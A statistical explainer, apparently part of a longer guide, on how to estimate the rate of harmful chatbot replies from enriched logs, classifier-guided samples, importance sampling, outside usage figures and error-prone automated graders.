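Suppose a team labels a large random sample of turns and, to save storage, keeps every harmful turn but only one in 1,000 of the harmless ones. Its archive holds 500 harmful turns and 2,000 harmless ones. Each archived harmless turn represents 1,000, so the original sample had about 2,000,000 harmless turns, and the base rate is 500/2,000,500, or about 0.025%. Dividing by the sampling fraction is called *inverse-probability weighting*, and the team can do it without knowing the base rate beforehand.

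The ratio between the two sampling fractions is enough to recover the rate. The odds of harm in the archive are 500 to 2,000, or 0.25. A harmful turn was 1,000 times as likely as a harmless one to stay in the archive, so the odds in the original sample were 0.00025.

Usually, though, nobody knows what fraction of the harmful turns a log contains, because nobody has counted the harmful turns. The team can instead select turns by something it knows about every turn before grading, such as an automatic classifier's score. It then knows the sampling fractions because it chose them.

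### A two-stage sample

In a two-stage design, a classifier first scores a large random sample of traffic. People or a careful automated grader then label some of the turns it flagged and some it did not. For example, the classifier might flag 0.5% of 1,000,000 random turns, and the team might review 1,000 turns from each group.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 5,000 | 995,000 |
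| Reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Found harmful | 400 | 0 |
| Turns that each reviewed turn stands for | 5 | 995 |
| Estimated harmful turns | 2,000 | 0, but possibly up to about 3,000 |
| Contribution to the base rate | 0.2% | 0% to 0.3% |

Of the 2,000 reviewed turns, 20% were harmful, which is about a hundred times too high as an estimate of the base rate. After weighting, the flagged turns contribute 0.2 percentage points to the estimated rate. The sampling error on this contribution is small, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.185 to 0.215 percentage points.

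The unflagged turns may still include harmful ones, even though reviewers found none in a sample of 1,000. If 0.3% of the unflagged turns were harmful, a sample of that size would contain no harmful turns about 5% of the time, so 0.3% is the usual upper limit at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is about 3 divided by the number of units reviewed. The base rate could therefore be between about 0.2% and 0.5%. A single harmful turn in the unflagged sample would have represented 995 others and raised the estimate from 0.2% to 0.3%.

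The next labels would be more useful on unflagged turns, even though reviewers find more harm in the flagged ones. Reviewing the remaining 4,000 flagged turns would remove the sampling error from the flagged part but would not reduce the possible extra 0.3 points from unflagged turns. Reviewing 4,000 more unflagged turns without finding harm would lower that limit to 0.06 points. Lowering it to 0.02, a tenth of the flagged part, would require 15,000 unflagged turns with no harm among them. It would also require a very reliable grader, because at this level even a few false alarms among the unflagged turns would badly distort the estimate.

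In the same data, the classifier caught about 2,000 harmful turns and may have missed anywhere from none to 3,000, so its sensitivity could be anything from 40% to 100%. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that this should mean precision and recall (another name for sensitivity). They propose estimating recall by dividing content into groups by classifier score and labelling a random sample from each. A poor classifier makes this estimate more uncertain but doesn't bias it, because its mistakes would show up in the random samples.

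This protection disappears if the team reviews only flagged turns. Unflagged turns then have no chance of selection, and weighting cannot correct for this, so the 0.2% becomes a lower bound.

### How large a plain random sample has to be

The simplest design with known sampling fractions gives every turn the same chance of being labelled. If a team labels n random turns and the base rate is π, the expected number of harmful turns is nπ and the relative standard error of the estimated rate is about 1/√(nπ). At a base rate of 0.1%, 100,000 labelled turns should include about 100 harmful ones, which gives a relative standard error of 10% and a 95% interval of roughly 0.08% to 0.12%.

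| Base rate | Labels for a 10% relative standard error | Labels for a 95% chance of at least one harmful turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 10,000,000 | 300,000 |

These numbers assume independent turns. If a team takes several turns from each conversation, it will need more of them, because harmful turns cluster.

A two-stage sample can require far fewer labels than a plain random sample. The filter from the invented log catches 90% of harmful turns and flags 1% of harmless ones. At a base rate of 0.1%, a team that divided its labels optimally between flagged and unflagged turns would need about 17,000 for a 10% relative standard error, a sixth of the number for a plain random sample. Of those labels, 77% should go to the unflagged turns, because the tenth of harmful turns that the filter misses is spread over 99%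 of the traffic.

However, those 13,000 or so unflagged turns would contain only one or two harmful ones on average, and quite often none. A team that found none would calculate its standard error from the flagged turns alone and overestimate the precision of its estimate. It should also report the upper limit from the rule of three.

Researchers can also combine a random sample, which provides π for the intercept correction, with an enriched log, which provides enough harmful turns to compare one kind of prompt with another. At a base rate of 0.01%, a million random turns would contain about 100 harmful ones, a tenth of the number in the invented log.

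### Giving every item its own probability

A team can go beyond two groups and let each item's chance of selection rise smoothly with its classifier score. Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, has done this every day for over a year, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe. Their target is the share of views that go to content violating a policy. They draw items with probabilities proportional to the number of views multiplied by a risk score, have a language model label them, and then divide by the probabilities. For a log of turns, in which each turn counts once, the estimate would be

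π̂ = Σ(yᵢ/pᵢ) / Σ(1/pᵢ)

where yᵢ is 1 if turn i is harmful and 0 if not, and pᵢ is its probability of selection. The classifier influences which items the team labels but never supplies a label itself.

In three policy areas, using the risk score increased the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 compared with sampling by views alone. But too much enrichment can make the estimate less precise. In simulations with 10,000 labels, Dobi and colleagues raised the score to different powers before using it to sample. The first power made the confidence interval about 46% narrower than ignoring the score did, and squaring the score narrowed it by about a further 15%. The fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as the first power did, because it favors high scores so strongly that a violating item with a low score rarely enters the sample, and when one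 does, its very large weight dominates the estimate.

To watch for this, Pinterest reports an *effective sample size*, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the two-stage example, where the weights are 5 and 995, it is about 1,010. By this measure, the 2,000 labels are only slightly more informative than 1,000 equally weighted labels, the number used on unflagged turns.

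Pinterest also adds a small constant to every score, so that every item has some chance of being sampled, and assigns a typical score to items that have none. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated classifier much worse, the confidence interval widened by 63%, but the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average. A team can therefore keep sampling with an ageing classifier, but it will need more labels to keep the interval as narrow.

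If the team also wants a model of risk, it can use the sampling probabilities to correct the intercept instead of weighting the data. Lee and colleagues describe a version for grouped data that adds a fixed term to the intercept for each group, equal to the logarithm of the group's sampling fraction for cases divided by its sampling fraction for controls. Wang, Zhang and Wang (2021), in *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data*, extend this to a separate probability for every control when all cases are kept. They prove that with large samples and a correct model, this correction is at least as precise as inverse weighting. A control with a tiny sampling probability gets a huge weight under inverse weighting, but the correction uses the logarithm of that probability, which grows in size much more slowly as the probability shrinks.

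### Importance sampling

The same arithmetic works on a language model's replies. A model generates words partly at random, so one prompt can produce many different replies, of which perhaps only one in 10,000 is harmful. *Importance sampling* draws replies from a second model that produces harmful ones more often, then weights each reply by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the second. This is enrichment with known weights, since both models assign a probability to every reply.

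Suppose 50 of 500 replies from the second model are harmful, and the real model is a thousand times less likely to write each of them. The 50 replies then count as 0.05, and the estimated risk is 0.05/500, or one in 10,000. With 500 replies from the real model, a tester would have about a 5% chance of seeing any harmful replies. The method is unbiased as long as the second model can produce every reply that the real one can. If the second model hardly ever produces some of the harmful replies that the real model writes, most runs will miss them and their estimates will be too low.

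*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five openly available models with 313 harmful requests, using an automated judge to label the replies. Its estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate risks of about one in 10,000. Such small risks are common. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it picked the most likely next word at every step, but when it generated 10,000 random replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

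Each of these estimates is the risk for one query. Angell and colleagues also had another model reword the requests 25 times, without trying to elicit harmful output, and the risk often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the estimated risk with Phi-4 went from about one in a million to 19%. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk when the next user words the same request differently. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside auditors often don't have.

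To get a base rate, an analyst would have to average these risks over prompts drawn at random from the target population. Angell and colleagues used benchmark queries, and they say a realistic model of users' prompts would be valuable future work. They used a sample of 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst risks among unseen queries, but the unseen queries came from the same set.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, vary the prompts and keep the model's choice of words fixed. They generate artificial prompts from a precisely defined distribution and use as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often these lead to extremely long or repetitive replies. They caution against treating the results as estimates of how common such replies are in deployment, because real users' prompts don't come from that distribution.

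Even with prompts from real traffic, how much importance sampling helps depends on how the risk is spread across prompts. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 leads to a harmful reply half the time and the rest never do, so the base rate is 0.005%. A million random prompts would include about 100 dangerous ones. With one ordinary reply per prompt, the relative standard error would be about 14%. If importance sampling gave the exact risk of every sampled prompt, the error would still be 10%, because the number of dangerous prompts in the sample would vary by chance. If every prompt carried the same 0.005% risk, however, an analyst could estimate the base rate by using importance sampling on a single prompt.

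## Borrowing summary statistics from other evaluations

The corrections in the previous section require either a count of harmful replies in ordinary traffic or a record of how turns entered the log. An analyst outside the company often has neither, but may have a published figure about how people use the product, such as the share of turns in which users ask for role-play. That figure can determine the base rate when combined with an enriched log, even though producing it doesn't require judging any replies.

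### A rate from an average without harm labels

Let μ be the average of some feature over all turns in the target population, μ1 its average over the harmful turns and μ0 its average over the harmless ones. For a yes-or-no feature, these averages are shares. Every turn is either harmful or harmless, so the overall average mixes the other two in proportions that depend on the base rate:

μ = πμ1 + (1 − π)μ0

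Solving for π gives

π = (μ − μ0)/(μ1 − μ0).

The log supplies μ1 and μ0, which enrichment doesn't distort, and the outside source supplies μ.

In the invented log, role-play requests appear in 60% of the cases and 10% of the controls. If no turn on the product were harmful, the overall share would be 10%, and if every turn were harmful it would be 60%. Suppose the operator reports a share of 10.05%. That is a thousandth of the way from 10% to 60%:

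π = (0.1005 − 0.10)/(0.60 − 0.10) = 0.001, or 0.1%.

The analyst can now correct the intercept as before, from −0.81 to −7.72.

This doesn't contradict the earlier proof that the log fits any base rate. The populations that could have produced the log match each other in feature frequencies within harmful turns and within harmless turns, but their overall frequencies depend on the base rate. Role-play would appear in 10.5% of all turns if the base rate were 1%, and in 10.0005% if it were 0.001%, so the outside average matches only one of these populations.

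The feature can also be whether a filter flags the turn, rather than a property of the prompt. The invented filter flags 90% of harmful turns and 1% of harmless ones, so if it flags 1.089% of all turns, the base rate is (0.01089 − 0.01)/(0.90 − 0.01), which is again 0.1%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how many people are ill from the share who test positive on an imperfect test. An overall flag rate is probably the most useful figure an evaluator could find, because developers design filters to respond as differently as possible to harmful and harmless turns.

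### Conditions on the three averages

The formula fails if μ1 equals μ0, because a feature that is equally common in harmful and harmless turns has the same overall average at every base rate. If μ1 and μ0 are close, small errors in the outside share cause large errors in the estimate. For example, if role-play appeared in 11% of cases and 10% of controls, an error of 0.01 percentage points in the outside share would move the estimated base rate by a full percentage point.

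All three averages must also describe the same population. Suppose the outside figure comes from a similar product whose base rate is also 0.1%, but whose users ask for role-play in 12% of harmless turns. The overall share there is about 12.05%, and the formula returns a base rate of 4.1%. A similar error can occur within one product if the operator counts "act as my French tutor" as role-play and whoever assembled the log doesn't, or if one share is per conversation and the other per turn. An operator might also remove conversations that break its rules before computing usage statistics. The published average would then describe mostly harmless traffic, and the estimate would be too close to zero.

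The estimate is more sensitive to errors in some of the three averages than in others. If role-play really appears in only 35% of the product's harmful turns, and the log shows 60% because whoever assembled it favoured such cases, the true base rate is 0.2%, twice the estimate. If role-play really appears in 9.9% of harmless turns instead of 10%, the true base rate is 0.3%, three times the estimate. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the controls therefore matters more than an error of 25 points in the cases. Yet red teams take great care over the harmful examples and often collect the harmless ones as an afterthought.

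The formula can also return a negative base rate, which is impossible. For example, an outside share of 9.9% would give −0.2%. A negative result can mean that the populations don't match, but with only 1,000 controls and a true rate of 0.1%, chance alone would produce one almost half the time. Rounding it up to zero would hide the problem from the reader.

### Fitting the log and the outside averages together

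The formula uses one average and treats it as exact. Shi and colleagues developed an estimator that uses several outside averages, accounts for the noise in them, and fits the logistic model at the same time. It uses *empirical likelihood*, a method that represents an unknown distribution by putting weights on the observed data points, without assuming the distribution's shape.

Each logged turn, whether case or control, gets a weight pᵢ, which represents the frequency of its features among harmless turns. By the tilt equation, the frequency of the same features among harmful turns is pᵢ exp(α* + βxᵢ). The weights must satisfy three constraints:

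Σ pᵢ = 1

Σ pᵢ exp(α* + βxᵢ) = 1

Σ pᵢ [π exp(α* + βxᵢ) + (1 − π)] h(xᵢ) = μ

The first two constraints make the frequencies add up to 1 among harmless turns and among harmful turns. The last is the mixture identity, where h(x) is the feature with an outside average. The base rate π appears only in this last constraint, so without an outside average it could take any value.

Subject to these constraints, the method looks for the values that maximise

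Σ [yᵢ(α* + βxᵢ) + log pᵢ] − N(μ̃ − μ)²/(2V),

where yᵢ is 1 for a case and 0 for a control. The sum is the log-likelihood of the log. The term after it is a penalty for noise in the outside figure: μ̃ is the published average, N is the number of turns behind it, V is the variance of the feature and μ is the true average, which the method estimates along with everything else. (With several outside averages, μ becomes a vector and V a matrix.) If 10,000 turns lie behind the published role-play share, moving μ one percentage point away from it costs about 5.5 units of log-likelihood, which is a heavy price. If only 100 turns lie behind it, the same move costs 0.055, and the fit can depart from the published share almost freely.

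The analyst needs to know N but can calculate V. For a yes-or-no feature, V is μ(1 − μ). For other features, Shi and colleagues start from an arbitrary value, fit the model, compute V from the fitted weights and base rate, and refit until the estimates stop changing, which usually takes a few rounds. They prove that using the true V, or a consistent estimate of it, gives the smallest possible variance in large samples. With enough data, an arbitrary value still leads to the right answer, but less precisely. If the outside sample is much larger than the log, the analyst can drop the penalty and treat the published average as exact.

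With only one outside average, for a feature already in the model, the estimator returns the same base rate as the simple formula. There is one equation and one unknown, so the fit can match the published figure exactly and the penalty is zero. The method becomes useful when there are more averages than unknowns. Suppose the operator publishes both a role-play share of 10.05%, which implies a base rate of 0.10%, and a flag rate of 1.1%, which implies 0.11%. The estimator combines them into a single base rate, giving more weight to the more informative average.

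Shi and colleagues also prove that adding an outside average never increases the large-sample variance, provided that every average describes the log's own population. If the role-play share were 20%, it would imply a base rate of 20%, and sampling error could not explain the gap between that and the 0.11% from the flag rate. The combined fit would still produce a single number between them, perhaps with a misleadingly small standard error. An analyst should therefore apply the simple formula to each average separately before combining them, and investigate any large disagreement.

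### Tests with known answers

Shi and colleagues tried the method on simulated logs of 4,000 to 4,800 units with two numerical features. The true rate was either 6.7% or 11.6%, and cases made up a sixth, a third or half of each log. Without outside data, the ordinary logistic fit overestimated the rate by an average of 5 to 43 percentage points, depending on the set-up, because it reproduced the share of cases in the log. For example, when half of the log consisted of cases and the true rate was 6.7%, the estimate was 50%. With the outside means of the two features, the average error was less than 0.05 percentage points in every set-up. An outside sample the size of the log was large enough to supply those means.

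The outside means made the slopes slightly more precise in some set-ups. With them, however, the method's estimated standard error for the intercept was often about twice the actual spread of the estimates across the 1,000 simulated logs, so its 95% confidence intervals were conservative, containing the true value about 99% of the time. A more serious limitation is that Shi and colleagues report only the average error of the estimated rate, not how widely the estimates scatter. An estimator that is right on average can still be far off in any one log, and the risk grows as the rate falls well below the 6.7% they tested.

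They then used medical records of 752 people, 264 of whom had diabetes. They split the records in half at random, drew 100 people with diabetes and 100 without from one half to form a log, and took the average glucose level, number of pregnancies and body mass index from the other half. Over 100 repetitions, the average estimate of the diabetes rate was 35.4%, compared with 35.1% in the full data and 50% in the log.

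That result is less impressive than it looks because the outside averages came from a random split of the same population. The two halves differed only by chance, and the same procedure measured every feature in both. The split is a fair test of the arithmetic, but it doesn't test what happens when an evaluator takes the averages from another company's usage report.

In a follow-up, *Deep non-parametric logistic model with case-control data and external summary information*, Shi, Zheng and Yu (2024) tested the simple formula with a more flexible model. They estimated the base rate as (μ − μ0)/(μ1 − μ0), then used it to weight the cases and controls while training a neural network. The mixture identity holds whatever shape the risk takes, so the base rate estimate doesn't require the logistic model to be linear. They tried the method on a census dataset where 24% of people earned more than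 $50,000 a year, and the only outside figure they used was the average age in a random sample of 2,000 people. The network's predictions were close to those of one trained on most of the full dataset. Here too, the outside sample came from the same dataset as the case-control sample.

### Which outside figures help

Only some of the numbers in system cards, usage reports and benchmark papers carry information about the base rate. The table combines several kinds of these numbers with the invented log, assuming that the product's true base rate is 0.1% and ignoring sampling error.

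| Outside figure | Example | Base rates that fit it and the log |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a feature over all turns | Role-play in 10.05% of turns | 0.1% |
| Unlabelled prompts from the same traffic | 10,000,000 prompts, 1,005,000 with role-play | 0.1% |
| Risk at a known feature value | 0.597% of role-play turns harmful | 0.1% |
| Risk model fitted to ordinary traffic | Intercept −7.72, slope 2.60 | 0.1% |
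| Second log, for another harm | Role-play in 30% of cases, 10% of controls | Many, unless the feature has three or more values |
| Odds ratio from another log | 13.5 | Any |
| Attack success rate on a benchmark | 35% of attempts successful | Any |

#### Unlabelled prompts

A random sample of prompts from the target population is at least as good as a published average, since the analyst can compute any average from it. They can also choose which feature to average after seeing the log. For example, they could train a classifier to separate the log's cases from its controls using the prompts alone, run it on the unlabelled sample and use the fraction it flags as μ.

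Quan, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient semi-supervised inference for logistic regression under case-control studies*, use the whole sample instead of a few averages. They compare how common a feature value is among the controls with how common it is in all traffic. The ratio of the first frequency to the second is (1 − risk at that value)/(1 − π). In the invented product, this ratio is 0.9950 for role-play turns and 1.0006 for the rest. These two ratios and the slope from the log determine the intercept. If the feature were unrelated to harm, both ratios would be 1 at every base rate, so the method requires a nonzero slope.

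Their estimator makes the best possible use of the data in large samples if the logistic model is right. When the unlabelled sample is far larger than the log, it performs as though the analyst knew the true distribution of the features. Quan and colleagues warn that the estimator may not give consistent estimates if the logistic model is wrong. An analyst who doubts the model can use the simple formula, which doesn't require a model.

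Engineers might instead use *self-training*, in which a model labels the unlabelled examples and then learns from its own labels. Quan and colleagues compared their method with self-training and a related technique, using simulated logs of 80 cases and 400 controls, plus 4,800 unlabelled examples. All the methods distinguished cases from controls about equally well, but the two standard techniques estimated the overall rate poorly because they treat the log as a random sample.

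A team that has both the prompts and the replies can more simply label a random sample of the replies. Unlabelled prompts are more useful to an outsider who can't see the replies, or to a team that can't afford enough labels.

#### Risks at known feature values

Sometimes a company publishes the rate of harmful replies for one kind of use, such as role-play. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Using covariate-specific disease prevalence information to increase the power of case-control studies*, developed a method for the medical version of this, in which a disease registry reports how common an illness is at various levels of a risk factor. If φ is the risk of harm among role-play turns, Bayes' rule gives

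π/(1 − π) = [φ/(1 − φ)] × (μ0/μ1).

When φ is 0.597%, the odds of harm are 0.0060. In the log, role-play is six times as common among harmful turns as among harmless ones, so dividing the odds by six gives 0.0010, or a base rate of 0.1%.

This figure is based on harm labels, so it is much more robust than a feature average. Suppose the log's controls included 110 role-play requests instead of 100. The estimate from the known risk would rise from 0.10% to 0.11%. The estimate from the overall role-play share would fall from 0.1% to −1.9%, because that method depends on the tiny difference between the overall share, 10.05%, and the share among the controls. The known risk would work even for a feature unrelated to harm, since the risk at each of its values would then equal the base rate.

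A team can use this to label fewer turns. If it labels 10,000 random turns at a base rate of 0.1%, it should find about 10 harmful ones, for a relative standard error of about 32%. If it labels 10,000 random role-play turns instead, it should find about 60. After allowing for the sampling error in the log's ratio of six, the relative standard error of the base rate is about 16%. Getting that from random turns of every kind would take about 38,000 labels. This works only if the log's harmful cases are representative of the product's harmful turns. If role-play is overrepresented among the log's cases, the estimated base rate will be too low.

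Qin, Liu and Li (2022) explain in *A selective review of statistical methods using calibration information from similar studies* that an outside figure for the risk of harm in one range of a feature is enough to identify the base rate. A single figure doesn't make the slopes more precise. Figures for several ranges give more equations than unknowns, and the extra equations make the slope for that feature more precise but barely affect the slopes for other features.

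The extra outside information can also do harm when it is wrong. In a supplement, Qin and colleagues simulated studies of 2,000 cases and 2,000 controls and fed their method outside risks that were all 5% or 10% too high or too low. They then tested for an interaction between two features when none existed. The false positive rate, which should have been 5%, ranged from 5.9% to 11.4%. A correct logistic model fitted to the log alone would have given a valid test. An analyst who needs both a base rate and reliable slopes can estimate the slopes from the log alone and use the outside risks only for the intercept.

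#### Risk models from ordinary traffic

An outside team may have used a random sample of traffic to fit a model that predicts harm from a few features. *Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Model Calibration Using Summary-Level Information* (Chatterjee, Chen and colleagues, 2016) shows how to combine the coefficients of such a model with a case-control sample that records more features. Together they identify every parameter of the fuller model, including its intercept. A known base rate is the special case in which the outside model has only an intercept.

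The outside model doesn't have to be correct. When a team fits a logistic model of harm against conversation length, fitting makes total predicted harm equal total observed harm, both unweighted and weighted by length. Both equalities hold in the fitted data even if the true relationship is a curve. The log's analyst can therefore require the fuller model to satisfy them too, which determines the overall level of risk.

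The basic method assumes that features have the same distribution in both sources, and *A Weighted Survival Regression Framework for Incorporating External Prediction Information* calls this assumption a key factor in the method's success. For cases where the assumption fails, Chatterjee and colleagues offer a version that takes the feature distribution from a separate reference sample. A chat product's unlabelled prompts could serve as this sample. An analyst should also check where the outside model's intercept came from, because if the other team fitted the model to an enriched log, the intercept reflects how that team assembled the log.

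#### Several logs from the same traffic

The pooling of logs for different harms, described earlier, works only under conditions that rule out many of the logs a team might want to pool, as Tang and colleagues show. The two logs must come from populations with the same distribution of features, so that the mixture identity has the same left-hand side for both:

πA μ1A + (1 − πA)μ0A = πB μ1B + (1 − πB)μ0B

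A single yes-or-no feature gives one equation for the base rates of the two harms, so many pairs of rates satisfy it. A feature with three values, such as the number of earlier repeats of a request, gives two independent equations. Tang and colleagues therefore require at least three feature values with different risks. A harm's base rate can be identified only if the harm is related to the features, and the two harms can't have both the same intercept and the same slopes.

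In their simulations with two logs totalling 500 units, and harms that affected 69% and 40% of the population, the estimated rates were within half a percentage point of the truth on average. The estimates were much less accurate when a condition failed. When the second harm was unrelated to the features, its rate was estimated at about 7%, though the true rate was 73%. When both logs covered harms with identical intercepts and slopes, the estimates were about 32 percentage points too low.

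Even in the favourable set-up, the standard errors were 8 to 9 percentage points, which is far too large for estimating the rate of a rare harm. A team with two logs from the same traffic would do better to look for a single outside flag rate.

#### Figures that leave the rate unknown

An odds ratio from another log can make the slope estimate more precise if both logs measure the same relationship, but it gives no information about the base rate, because it is the same at every base rate. *Improve the model of disease subtype heterogeneity by leveraging external summary data* uses outside case-control studies in this way, taking only their slopes and always treating the intercept as unknown.

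Attack success rates are more tempting to borrow because they are plentiful and resemble risks. Suppose a benchmark consists entirely of role-play prompts and 35% of its attempts succeed. If an analyst used 35% as the risk of harm among role-play turns, the formula above would give a base rate of 8.2%, when the true rate is 0.1%.

The formula is correct, but the benchmark's attack success rate is the wrong input. The formula requires the risk among the role-play requests that users actually make, most of which are for things like interview practice or bedtime stories, whereas the benchmark's role-play prompts were written to extract harmful replies. Both kinds of prompt have the same value of the recorded feature, but that feature captures only a small part of what makes a prompt dangerous. Recording more features would narrow the gap, but the analyst would still have to show that, among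 prompts with the same recorded features, the benchmark's are no more dangerous than the users'. An attack success rate can replace the risk at a known feature value only if the testers drew their prompts at random from real use and used the same model, unit and grader as the log.

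## Why rare behaviours make the estimate imprecise

If the outside role-play share is 10.05%, the invented product's base rate is 0.1%, provided that this share and the two from the log are exact. In practice, all three are estimated from samples. When harm is rare, the base rate estimate depends on a tiny difference between two much larger numbers, and ordinary sampling error can be many times larger than that difference.

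### The variance of the mixture estimate

The estimate is π̂ = (μ̂ − μ̂0)/(μ̂1 − μ̂0), where the hats mark shares computed from samples. A small error in μ̂ moves π̂ by that error divided by (μ1 − μ0). The same error in μ̂0 moves it by (1 − π) times as much, in the other direction, and the same error in μ̂1 by only π times as much. If the three samples are independent, the variances add up:

Var(π̂) ≈ [Var(μ̂) + (1 − π)² Var(μ̂0) + π² Var(μ̂1)] / (μ1 − μ0)²

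For small π this is close to

Var(π̂) ≈ [Var(μ̂) + Var(μ̂0)] / (μ1 − μ0)².

The invented log's 1,000 cases would add a relative error of only about 3% to the estimate. Its 1,000 controls would add much more. Their role-play share has a standard error of 0.95 percentage points, which becomes 1.9 points on the base rate after dividing by 0.5. Even if the outside share is exact, that error is 19 times the 0.1% base rate the analyst wants to measure.

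A relative standard error of 10% means a standard error of 0.0001. The variance of a single turn is 0.0904 for the outside prompts and 0.09 for the controls, so the required number of each is

(0.0904 + 0.09) / (0.0001 × 0.5)² ≈ 72 million.

An analyst who labelled random turns would get the same precision from 100,000 of them.

A feature that is rare among controls and common among cases gives a much more precise estimate, because a rare feature has a small variance. If 0.1% of controls and 90% of cases have it, about 360,000 outside prompts and as many controls are enough. The table gives the numbers for a 10% relative standard error at four base rates. Each entry in the last two columns is the number of outside prompts the analyst needs, and the same number of controls is also needed.

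| Base rate | Labelled random turns | Role-play (10% of controls, 60% of cases) | Sharper feature (0.1% of controls, 90% of cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 740,000 | 13,000 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 72 million | 360,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 million | 7.2 billion | 26 million |
| 0.001% | 10 million | 720 billion | 2.5 billion |

When the base rate falls tenfold, the figures in the first column rise tenfold, but those in the role-play column rise about a hundredfold, because the required sample grows with the square of the precision. At a base rate of 6.7%, the lowest in the simulations by Shi and colleagues, role-play would need only about 18,000 of each.

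The controls also take a lot of work to collect, because someone has to confirm that they are harmless. A team that graded 360,000 random turns to collect its controls would find about 360 harmful ones. Counting those would give the base rate with a relative standard error of about 5%, better than the 10% the team was aiming for. The mixture estimate therefore saves work only if trustworthy controls already exist.

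Random sampling can miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million (the chance is about 10%). For failures this rare, they suggest a design like the two-stage sample.

### The same formula for an imperfect test

Features as sharp as the one in the last column are usually the verdicts of a classifier or grader. For a flag, the mixture formula becomes

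π = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978, in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*. It matters even when the sample of turns is perfectly random, because an automated grader still makes mistakes.

Suppose the true rate is 10 harmful turns per 100,000, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

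| Per 100,000 turns | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All turns | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 9 | 100 | 109 |

About 92% of the flags are false, and the raw flag rate is 11 times the true rate. With the right error rates, the formula recovers the true rate of 10 per 100,000. If the analyst assumes a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the formula gives 66 per 100,000, or 6.6 times the true rate. If the analyst assumes 0.11%, the estimate is slightly negative. An error in the sensitivity distorts the estimate much less. Assuming 45% instead of 90%, for example, would give 20 per 100,000.

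Dobi and colleagues explain that when a behaviour is rare, false positives can distort its measured rate far more than missed cases can. False positives inflate the measured rate by a proportion roughly equal to the false-positive rate divided by the true rate, which grows without limit as the behaviour gets rarer. Missed cases can lower the measured rate only by the share of cases the grader misses. Pinterest therefore writes its grader's prompts to minimise false positives while keeping sensitivity above a set minimum. It also checks any sudden rise in measured prevalence before trusting it, because grader errors mostly push the figure up when violations are rare.

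Measuring a false-positive rate this small is hard. A team that tested the grader on 1,000 harmless turns would have a 37% chance of seeing no false alarms. If that happened, it might assume a false-positive rate of zero and report a base rate of 121 per 100,000. With 10,000 harmless turns, it should see about ten false alarms, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.05% to 0.18% for the false-positive rate. Over that interval, the corrected base rate runs from nearly 70 per 100,000 to below zero. The team would need about 12 million confirmed harmless turns to reduce the relative error from this source to 10%.

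### Correcting language-model graders

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 apply the correction to graders that are language models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimates the grader's two error rates from a *calibration set*, a smaller set of outputs that people have also labelled. The paper's confidence interval accounts for sampling error in both the graded outputs and the calibration set. In simulations with 1,000 graded answers and 200 calibration labels, the interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, even though the grader passed 30% of the wrong answers.

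They also ask whether a team would do better to ignore the grader and have people label random outputs. Suppose grading is free and only human labels cost money. None of the seven graders they tried beat human labels alone on a benchmark of human preferences between chatbot answers, though one did on an easier benchmark. Rare harm is a tougher case. By their formula, at a base rate of 0.1%, a grader with 90% sensitivity would need a false-positive rate below about 0.07% to be worth calibrating.

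The main alternative to Rogan and Gladen's formula is *prediction-powered inference*, which starts from the grader's flag rate and adjusts it by the average difference between human and grader labels in the calibration set. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this method is more precise than Rogan and Gladen's formula in large samples, unless the grader is perfect. They also compared the methods on human votes between pairs of chatbots, using 10% of the votes, or roughly 40 to 50, for calibration. The 90% intervals from Rogan and Gladen's formula were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which is close to no information on a scale from 0 to 1. The intervals from a tuned version of prediction-powered inference were 0.27 to 0.30 wide.

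Their simulations cover true rates from 10% to 90%, and the advantage of using a grader shrinks below that range. With the grader from the worked example and a true rate of 10 per 100,000, even unlimited grading would reduce the number of human labels needed by only about 7%, according to their variance formula.

Prediction-powered inference also needs a calibration set with the same share of harmful outputs as the target population, which rules out an enriched log. In the invented example, half the outputs in the log are harmful, but the filter flags only 45.5% of all outputs there. The method would add the difference of 4.5 percentage points to the target population's flag rate of 1.089% and report 5.6%, when the true rate is 0.1%. Lee and colleagues show that Rogan and Gladen's formula still works when the shares differ, as long as the grader's sensitivity and false-positive rate are the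 same in the log and the target population. An analyst with a random sample of human labels should therefore prefer prediction-powered inference, while one with only an enriched log has to use Rogan and Gladen's formula and accept the wide interval.

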